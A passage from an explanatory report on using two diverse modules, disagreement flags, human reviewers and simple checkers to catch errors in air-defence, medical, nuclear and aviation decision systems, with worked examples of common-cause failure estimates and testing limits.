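The other quantities in the rule change too. Reviewers may correct fewer errors on a kind of aircraft they have never seen, which lowers r and raises the q needed to justify a review. If an adversary sends the new aircraft, L may be much higher, which lowers the required q, so the best threshold could move in either direction.

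Operators will find missed errors in records from normal operation only if they also review some unflagged tracks, chosen at random. Before the system enters service, designers can also leave one type of aircraft out of the data, set the threshold, test it on the omitted type, and repeat this for each type. If the best threshold varies widely, they have reason to distrust any single value, though even a stable threshold may fail on an aircraft unlike any in the records.

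## Do people decide better when they are told that modules disagree?

Experiments suggest that people who see a disagreement become less likely to follow a wrong answer, but often less likely to follow a right one too. Whether their decisions improve overall depends mainly on how often they are right about the flagged cases.

### What a fallible reviewer achieves

In the ImageNet test, Fridman and colleagues assumed a perfect review of the 23.3% of images that were flagged, which left only the classifiers' shared errors, 10.7% of all images. If the reviewer is instead wrong on a share w of the flagged images, the result is:

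total error = 10.7% + w × 23.3%

If a reviewer is wrong on 20% of the flagged images, the total error is about 15.4%, compared with the main classifier's 25.2%. Review stops helping when the reviewer's error rate on the flagged images reaches about 62%, because the main classifier is also wrong on 62% of them.

The published error rates imply that both classifiers' labels were wrong on about 41% of the flagged images. Even a reviewer who always picked the right label when there was one would leave a total error of about 20%. To do better, the reviewer has to think of a label that neither classifier proposed.

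When two modules give different yes-or-no answers, one of them must be right, which can raise the accuracy an operator needs to improve on the better module. If module A is right in 70% of disagreements, an operator who is right in 65% of them makes the system less accurate than A alone.

Unfamiliar cases may be hard for people too. In the earlier example of 10,000 radar tracks, two equally reliable modules flagged 50 unfamiliar tracks, and module A was right about half of them. An operator who has never seen such an aircraft and has to guess will also be right about half the time, so the number of errors stays the same even though the modules flagged the right tracks. To improve on A, the operator needs new information, such as a reply from the pilot, or a safe action that doesn't depend on knowing the answer.

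### Flags that are usually wrong

Operators may respond slowly or not at all to flags that are usually false. Sorkin and Woods argued in 1985 that designers should judge an alarm together with the person who monitors it, because the setting that works best for the alarm alone may not work best for the pair. Suppose a sensitive comparator flags 90% of dangerous tracks, but also so many harmless ones that the operator checks only 60% of flags. The operator then checks 54% of the dangerous tracks. A less sensitive comparator might flag only 75% of the dangerous tracks, but if the operator checks 90% of its flags, the operator checks about 68% of those tracks overall.

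Unhelpful disagreement can also change what people decide. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's predictions, 15 of which were right. Some also saw a second opinion from another person. These opinions agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

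Workers who saw second opinions followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but they also rejected it more often when it was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly. The AI was wrong on only five reviews, so a second opinion that contradicted it on 14 reviews must have contradicted at least nine right answers, which helps to explain the result. Lu and colleagues also suspect that such contradictions limited the benefit. In a second experiment with 516 people, the results were similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinions to a person or to another AI model.

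In a third experiment, with 336 people, some could request a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only in the group where second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This suggests that people can sometimes tell when they need another view. However, a warning system can't rely on operators to ask for one, because an operator who suspects nothing has no reason to ask.

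### Conflicting advice from several AI systems

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested 348 people on yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. In the main study, each participant made 50 predictions, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right exactly 70% of the time, and participants averaged 64% before seeing advice.

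People advised by three AIs did better than people advised by one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, their accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 70.6% for people advised by one. People advised by five AIs did not do significantly better than people advised by one on any task. People were more accurate after seeing the advice than before, even when three AIs split two to one or five split four to one. When five AIs split three to two, people's accuracy did not improve significantly on any task, and their confidence fell on two tasks.

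Any disagreement between two modules is an even split, so the three-to-two result may be the best guide to how an operator would react when A and B disagree. But the AIs probably split most evenly on the hardest cases, where their advice was less useful, so the confusion that Tsuchiya and Baba describe may explain only part of the result. No group saw only the majority's answer, so the experiment can't show whether revealing a disagreement is better than hiding it.

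Experts did much better in a quiz tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues organised for 23 experienced players (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026). In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end, which is more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the right AI when either was right. In 5.5% of cases, the team found a right answer that neither it nor the AIs had given at first, so conflicting answers can lead people to a third one.

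The teams also got better at deciding which AI to believe. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. But conditions were favourable, because the question writers had aimed for questions on which people and AIs would have different strengths. The players also worked with the same AIs repeatedly, which gave them much more practice than an operator who sees one flag a month would get.

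### When no flag appears

If people treat agreement as proof, the absence of a flag can mislead them. Tsuchiya and Baba measured how often participants stuck with a correct first answer when most of the AIs were wrong. The table gives the averages for participants who saw three AIs.

| Task | Two AIs wrong, one right | All three AIs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% |
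| Wanting a second date | 65% | 32% |

When all three AIs were wrong about income, people whose first answer was right abandoned it about four times out of five. They had committed to that answer before seeing any advice, so asking operators to judge a case first does not fully protect them. Following a unanimous panel was still sensible on average, because unanimous AIs were usually right, but it does harm when the AIs share an error, which a comparator misses.

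The quiz players resisted unanimous errors better. They gave up a right answer in just over 10% of cases when both AIs agreed on a wrong one, compared with 1.7% overall. They were more vulnerable when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other was right, failing to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

People who trust agreement too much could lose part of the benefit of flags. Suppose the reviewer who is wrong on 20% of flagged ImageNet images also glances at the unflagged ones and notices a quarter of the errors that the two classifiers share. The total error would be 12.7%. If the reviewer stopped glancing at unflagged images, the total error would return to 15.4%.

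### When doctors and AI disagree

Medical studies, where the doctor acts as one module and the AI as the other, show how hard it can be to know which to believe. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, counted how often each was right when they disagreed about a breast X-ray. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* did the same for fractures in children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones brittle, but included only cases where at least five radiologists contradicted the AI.

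| Readers | Disagreements | AI right | Readers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast X-rays, junior residents | 838 | 67% | 33% |
| Breast X-rays, senior residents | 380 | 63% | 37% |
| Breast X-rays, consultants | 319 | 55% | 45% |
| Brittle bones, five or more radiologists | 86 | 12% | 88% |

A junior resident who always deferred to the AI on breast X-rays would have been right in two-thirds of disagreements. The same habit would have failed badly with the brittle-bone patients, where the AI's errors were mostly missed fractures. The difference is partly due to the method, since five radiologists who agree are more reliable than one. But no fixed rule about whom to believe would have worked in both settings.

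Doctors often accept good advice from an AI. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reports 499 disagreements between clinicians and an AI about images of the ear. The clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of them and were right in 96% of those cases. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time. But the AI's advice was very good in this study, because the counts imply that the clinicians' first diagnoses were right in fewer than one in ten of the disagreements.

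Less experienced doctors may be worse at rejecting bad advice, even when they distrust it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 radiology residents assessed invented breast-imaging cases with an AI risk estimate that either fitted the case or conflicted with it. They chose the right next step 84% of the time when the estimate fitted and 67% when it conflicted. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the drop came from beginners, whose accuracy must have fallen from about 77% to 45%. As a group, the residents reported much less confidence in the conflicting estimates.

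### What a reviewer needs besides the flag

An operator who is told only that A and B disagree knows to look again, but not where. A more useful display would show that A gave a score of 0.2 because the aircraft is turning away, while B gave 0.8 because the turn matches a known attack manoeuvre. It would also show that both modules use the same radar track, so that the operator knows to check a different sensor.

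Confidence scores are a poor substitute for evidence. Quiz teams that relied on them to revise an answer were right only 52% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to scores that were not comparable between AIs, since one system may be right less often at 90% confidence than another at 80%. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or used wording close to the question's, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an AI was right. A display should therefore show evidence that the operator can check, such as the part of the track that matched the manoeuvre.

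*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a procedure of this kind. If the AI flagged a woman for recall but the human readers did not, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked on the image. They were told to recall women with subtle changes as well as obvious ones. Reviewers therefore know where to look and how cautious to be.

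The display should also show how much time remains and what will happen if the operator does nothing. The crew of Air France 447 had to diagnose a disagreement while flying by hand, whereas the false alarms of 1980 led bomber crews to start their engines, a step they could easily reverse. In air defence, a reasonable default might be to keep tracking the aircraft and alert nearby units, with a deadline for deciding whether to fire. Designers need to choose the default in advance, because an operator with 40 seconds left can't weigh the consequences of each kind of mistake.

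### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" for medicine in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. Under this rule, the physician in charge must get a second opinion from another physician if an autonomous diagnostic AI contradicts them, but nobody else needs to review the case if the AI agrees.

Kempt and Nagel's argument is mainly about reasons and responsibility. Two physicians who disagree can explain themselves, and one may persuade the other. Kempt and Nagel doubt that an AI can do this, so a physician who disagrees with one must either adopt a diagnosis that nobody can defend or overrule an accurate system without being able to question it. They compare this to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They think the first physician should not simply adopt that diagnosis.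 A second physician makes discussion possible again and keeps responsibility with people.

Part of this argument is out of date, since language models can now give reasons and answer objections. But the quiz results are a reason not to rely on that ability, because people sometimes trusted explanations that came with wrong answers. The point about responsibility does not depend on how well an AI explains itself.

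The rule also saves work. In the Singapore study, readers and the AI disagreed on 16% to 19% of X-rays. A second doctor would have to read only those, instead of every X-ray as in the double reading that many screening programmes use.

In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) use "disagreement" only for conflicts in which the physician's and the AI's diagnoses are both plausible, such as whether an image shows a very early cancer. They treat mistakes by the physician and malfunctions of the machine separately. If a physician has copied a patient's treatment history wrongly, or the AI has misread an image, someone should correct the error before asking for another opinion.

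British breast screening provides a close test of the rule. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past records of 50,000 women and had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases. Replacing the second human reader with AI reduced the workload and kept accuracy within the study's 5% margin of that of two human readers. The arbitrators overruled many of the AI's mistaken recalls, but they also overruled some correct recalls of women whose cancers were found later, between screenings or at the next one. People who review a disagreement can therefore dismiss a correct warning, particularly if the AI has detected something they can't easily see.

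Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) object to the rule in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full course of blood thinners, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient. Waiting for a second physician could delay urgent treatment. The second physician also has biases and might add to the uncertainty by recommending a third treatment.

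Pozzi and colleagues also point out that the AI and the physician may have different evidence. The AI may have compared the scan with those of many similar patients, while the physician has seen the patient and heard their worries about bleeding. The physician could use both kinds of evidence by prescribing a short course of blood thinners, without deciding that either side was wrong. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no single procedure suits every disagreement.

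Compromise works when a treatment can be adjusted by degrees, but an air-defence operator must either fire a missile or not. Hospitals could also reduce delay by setting a deadline and a default treatment for emergencies. Either of two physicians may be wrong, but a physician who decides alone has nobody to point out an oversight.

Their objection about agreement is harder to answer. The rule saves work by skipping the second physician whenever the first agrees with the AI, even if both are wrong. Kempt and Nagel recognise the related danger that physicians may consult the AI before forming their own diagnosis. Physician and AI would then agree more often, and fewer cases would reach a second physician, but the diagnoses might be no better. As with unflagged radar tracks, a hospital could check a random sample of agreed cases, but checking 5% of them would catch only about 5% of the shared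 errors.

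## How do engineers judge whether the arrangement is safe enough?

Before two modules enter service, an engineer has to estimate how often both will be wrong at once and decide whether that is rare enough. Many safety engineers start with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a module's failures that they assume will strike every redundant module at the same time. If each of two modules fails with probability p, the model gives:

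P(both fail) = βp + ((1−β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers the rest, which the model treats as independent. With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. The probability of joint failure is therefore about 50 times the 0.000001 you get by assuming full independence. A third module would barely reduce the risk, because the shared failures would affect it too.

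### Choosing a value for beta

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist that engineers use to estimate β. It covers, for example, whether the channels are physically separate, whether they use different technology and how well the maintenance staff are trained. A better score gives a lower β, from 5% down to 0.5% for the unit that processes the signals, and from 10% down to 1% for sensors and devices such as valves.

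This method is for hardware failures, such as heat damaging two channels in the same cabinet. The standard gives no comparable score for software. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, quote the standard's statement that no formula for combining protective techniques will be correct for every application. They also cite DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, which states that engineers usually can't measure how much protection dissimilar programs provide.

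For design faults, β can lie far outside the standard's range. It is 100% for identical copies that receive the same input. For modules built separately by one process, it equals E[θ²]/E[θ], which is 42% in the earlier radar example with θ = 0.5 on unfamiliar tracks. Using different methods lowered it to 15%. For Knight and Leveson's experiment, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) calculate in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* that pairs with one program from each university failed together 1/64 as often as an average single program failed, which makes β about 1.6%.

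A single β also hides the difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases. In the same radar example, β is 0.1% on familiar tracks and 50% on unfamiliar ones. An engineer who measured β in ordinary traffic would badly underestimate it for the unfamiliar tracks that the warning is meant to catch.

It is also unknown whether β stays the same as modules improve. The pairs that failed 64 times less often than single programs also failed 30 times more often than independence would predict. If every program became 100 times as reliable, a case Popov and colleagues consider, pairs would fail together about once in 10 million cases if the first ratio held and about once in a billion if the second did, and there is no theoretical reason to expect one rather than the other.

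### Assuming that the modules fail together

Reactor protection systems shut a reactor down when readings become dangerous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally considered the probability of a shared design fault in these systems too hard to predict by ordinary analysis. So it has applicants assume that such a fault disables the redundant digital channels during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and work out what would happen next. They can use realistic rather than worst-case assumptions about the rest of the plant. An air-defence designer could similarly assume that both modules rate a real attacker harmless, and ask what else would alert the operator in time.

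*Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC's current guidance for reviewers, allows an applicant to show that the design prevents the shared fault, that something else would limit the harm, or that the consequences would be acceptable. If the applicant relies on diversity to rule out the fault, each part of the system must be able to do the job alone. The parts can't share a power supply, memory or communications link whose failure could disable the safety function, or a maintenance tool that could affect them all. Modules A and B would have trouble meeting these criteria because they rely on the same radar track.

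Applicants can also rule out a fault by testing, but only if they try every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A device with two inputs that can each take 4,096 values has about 17 million combinations, which can be tested in less than five hours at 1,000 a second. With four such inputs, testing every combination at the same rate would take nearly 9,000 years, and testing sequences would add to that. Exhaustive testing is therefore realistic only for very simple devices.

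In 2010 the NRC published a method for scoring how much diversity a system has, but it warns reviewers that the method has no benchmark and should never be the only evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, explain why such scores are hard to validate. An experiment that produced many versions of one system would be expensive, and its results might not apply to the next system. They regard keeping the development teams separate as the basic step, and recommend adding any other measure that is cheap, plausible and free of obvious side effects. They also expect that using modules that measure different things and work in different ways will help more than writing them in different programming languages.

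The policy has become more flexible. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the commissioners to let applicants use estimates of risk, even to justify omitting a diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved the change with edits in 2023. Under the NRC wording, an applicant must still provide a diverse backup if a shared fault would add significantly to the risk and other measures aren't shown to be adequate. The backup can be a person using manual controls if there is enough time. The rules may change again, since NRC (2025) proposed adopting a newer engineering standard for safety systems and NRC (2026) proposed a much wider overhaul of reactor licensing.

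Reviewers must also consider systems that only partly work. If one part of an emergency cooling system starts by mistake while the display shows that the whole system has started, operators may need longer to understand and correct the problem than if nothing had started. Operators face a similar difficulty when modules share an error that goes undetected.

### What testing can establish

If the target is modest, engineers can test the pair directly instead of making assumptions about shared failures. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in N, they need about 3N representative cases without a failure. For example, showing that both modules are wrong on fewer than 1 case in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases.

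For flight controls, the testing required would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means it would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure. Finding and repairing faults during the tests wouldn't shorten the work enough. In their most favourable example, the program processes one input a minute in use and testers run it 1,000 times faster, but finding the last fault needed to reach the target would still take 19 years.

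Testing each version to a moderate level and multiplying the results is valid only if the versions fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, the system runs once a second, and it fails if at least two versions fail together. If failures are independent, the chance of a system failure in one hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that without that assumption, the same test results are compatible with any chance from zero to about 1 in 100.

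Testing for independence has the same limit. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is over 300 times as often as independence predicts, but a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Experiments can therefore disprove independence among fairly unreliable programs, as Knight and Leveson's did, but can't establish it for extremely reliable ones.

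A long service record doesn't prove that the arrangement is safe enough either. On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers on a China Airlines A330 failed at almost the same time as it landed in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew stopped it about 30 feet before the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without a similar event.

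A decision-support system may not need a one-in-a-billion failure rate, so Butler and Finelli's argument is less damaging for it than for flight controls. But passing 300,000 tests on recorded tracks would reveal little about how the modules handle a drone that is not in those recordings.

### Is a second module worth its cost?

Diversity can be a sensible precaution even if nobody can measure its exact benefit. Popov and colleagues calculate from Knight and Leveson's data that a randomly chosen program has a 78% chance of ever failing in unlimited use, while a pair with one program from each university has a 22% chance of ever failing together. They count programs that passed every test as never failing. The pair reduces the risk by a factor of 64 on a single case, about 10 over 10,000 cases, and 3.5 over unlimited use. The benefit shrinks because even a rare shared failure becomes likely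 after enough cases.

Over a long life, the best protection is a module with no fault that matters. If two teams each have a 68% chance of producing one, independently of each other, there is a 90% chance that at least one module will be sound. A pair with one sound module can't make an undetected shared error. With three modules and majority voting, two must be sound, so each team would need an 80% chance of success for the same 90% chance overall.

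Engineers can build several versions or spend the same effort improving one. Les Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that three versions of ordinary quality with a majority vote would be more reliable than a single state-of-the-art version, even though the three versions did not fail independently. Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as reliability targets rose.

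In a reply, *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) checked this against data from two experiments. One was Knight and Leveson's, from which they removed the worst programs to imitate a better development process. The other was the later NASA-led experiment, which had 20 programs and included simulated sensor failures.

| Programs | Average failure rate, one program | Average failure rate, three with a vote | Improvement |
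|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, all 27 | 0.070% | 0.0037% | 19 times |
| Knight and Leveson, without the worst 10 | 0.0058% | 0.00010% | 59 times |
| NASA-led, conditions with fewest failures | 0.0038% | 0.0018% | 2 times |
| NASA-led, harder conditions | 0.64% | 0.010% | 64 times |

Knight and Leveson's data give Hatton some support, although the trend is uneven. Removing only the worst four programs reduces the improvement to a factor of 7. In the NASA-led experiment, voting generally helped less when the programs were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but conclude that nobody can assume diversity is always the better investment. A study of over 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website also found that using several versions helped less when the individual programs were more reliable.

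If three versions cost three times as much as one, voting is the better investment when spending the same money on a single version would reduce its failures by less than the factor in the last column. A good team might easily beat a factor of 2, but a factor of 59 would be much harder. This comparison leaves out the value of disagreement as a warning. With only one module, however good, an operator would need some other sign that it had met a case it couldn't handle.

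### A simple checker instead of an equal

The second module can be a checker that only tests whether the main module's output meets some basic condition. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a drone that an AI system flies inside an approved area. A conventional navigation system can check whether the drone is still inside and take over if it leaves. The checker needs no AI, so engineers can analyse it thoroughly.

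If the checker is simple enough, it might contain no faults at all. Engineers can then put an upper limit on the chance that both modules fail without assuming that their failures are independent. Suppose the main module fails on 1 case in 1,000, and engineers judge that there is a 1% chance that the checker has any fault. A checker with no faults never fails, and they can assume that a faulty one fails every time the main module does, which is the worst case. The chance that both fail on a given case is then at most 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The 1% figure is a judgment that testing alone can't confirm, and the argument assumes that a fault in the checker is no more likely when the main module is unreliable.

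Bloomfield and Rushby say that some situations are hard for any AI system, and that new kinds keep appearing as engineers collect more data. They therefore reject the simpler argument that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases will fail together once in 100 million.

They still think diverse AI systems are useful as a middle layer of protection. Nuclear plants often have an ordinary control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a thoroughly analysed shutdown system. A self-driving car could likewise have a main AI system, a different AI system used only for safety, and a simple emergency brake. Suppose the main system creates a danger once in 1,000 hours and the second system handles nine out of ten of these dangers. The brake then has to act only once in 10,000 hours. If the second system turns out to be less effective, the car will brake harshly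 more often, but the brake will still protect the passengers from the dangers it can detect.

A checker also needs accurate information. A checker that relies on the main system's list of nearby objects can't protect a pedestrian whom that system has missed. A checker with its own simple sensor may react late, react to harmless objects or miss some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at junctions. In air defence, a simple checker could confirm that an aircraft is inside a civilian flight corridor, but not that its crew is harmless.

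Checks inside a program can find errors that comparing outputs misses. Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall tested this in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), in which 24 programmers added checks to existing versions of the missile-launch program. The checks revealed faults that comparing 28 versions on a million inputs had missed, apparently because they examined intermediate steps as well as final results. But programmers differed greatly in how well they wrote checks. Some put good checks in the wrong place, and many checks reported errors that didn't exist. A designer could use both methods, since a self-check can catch a wrong answer that two modules agree on, and a comparison can catch errors that nobody wrote a check for.

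### Counting the operator as a safeguard

Adding an operator who misses 1 error in 10 may not cut the risk tenfold, as it would if the operator were one more independent module. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people tend either to ignore automation or to trust it completely. People and AI systems also understand a situation in different ways, so neither may be a good judge of the other. An operator who has already seen a module's answer may repeat its mistake, and β then applies to the operator too.

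More information doesn't always correct a mistaken belief. In the Kegworth air crash of 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew an earlier model in which the cabin air came from the right engine, so they shut down the right engine. Several instruments showed that the fault was in the left engine, but the pilots kept to their first belief. The left engine later failed, and 47 people died. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that an automated assistant should work out what the pilots wrongly believe and direct their attention to the evidence against it. In the radar example, if an operator had decided that a track was hostile, the assistant would show them the readings that suggest an airliner.

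### When redundancy adds risk

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. They add parts that can fail in unexpected ways, and they can encourage managers to take greater risks. They can also lead people to work less carefully because they expect someone else to catch mistakes. In 1966, for example, a metal plate that designers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing part of the fuel to melt.

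John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues in *When Failure Is an Option* (2009) that redundant parts in aircraft need another part to manage them, and that this part can fail too. He also argues that redundancy lets engineers calculate reliability figures too high to confirm by testing. These figures can give false confidence if the calculation leaves out hidden causes that could make several parts fail together.

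The China Airlines landing is an example of the first problem, because the comparison shut the computers down. Each computer compares commands from two internal channels. At touchdown the channels were slightly out of step while the pilot was using the rudder pedals, so their commands differed by more than the permitted amount. The first computer shut down, and so did each of the two that took over after it.

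Careless work can cancel the benefit of a second module if the modules share many failures. Suppose a carefully tested single module fails on 0.1% of cases, but two teams test less because they rely on each other, and their modules each fail on 0.3%. With β at 5%, both fail on about 0.015% of cases, so the pair is still much safer than the single module. With β at 42%, as in the radar example, both fail on about 0.13%, which is worse than the single module.

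Designers can limit these effects by keeping the comparator simple and allowing it to raise flags but not to switch modules off, so that a fault in it leaves the operator with both scores. Each team can be held to the standard its module would have to meet if it worked alone. Managers can make one named person responsible for reviewing flags, and occasionally insert test cases to see whether that person notices errors on which the modules agree. Engineers who report a joint failure rate can state how much of the figure comes from testing and how much from an assumed β, so that a commander doesn't mistake an assumption for a measurement.
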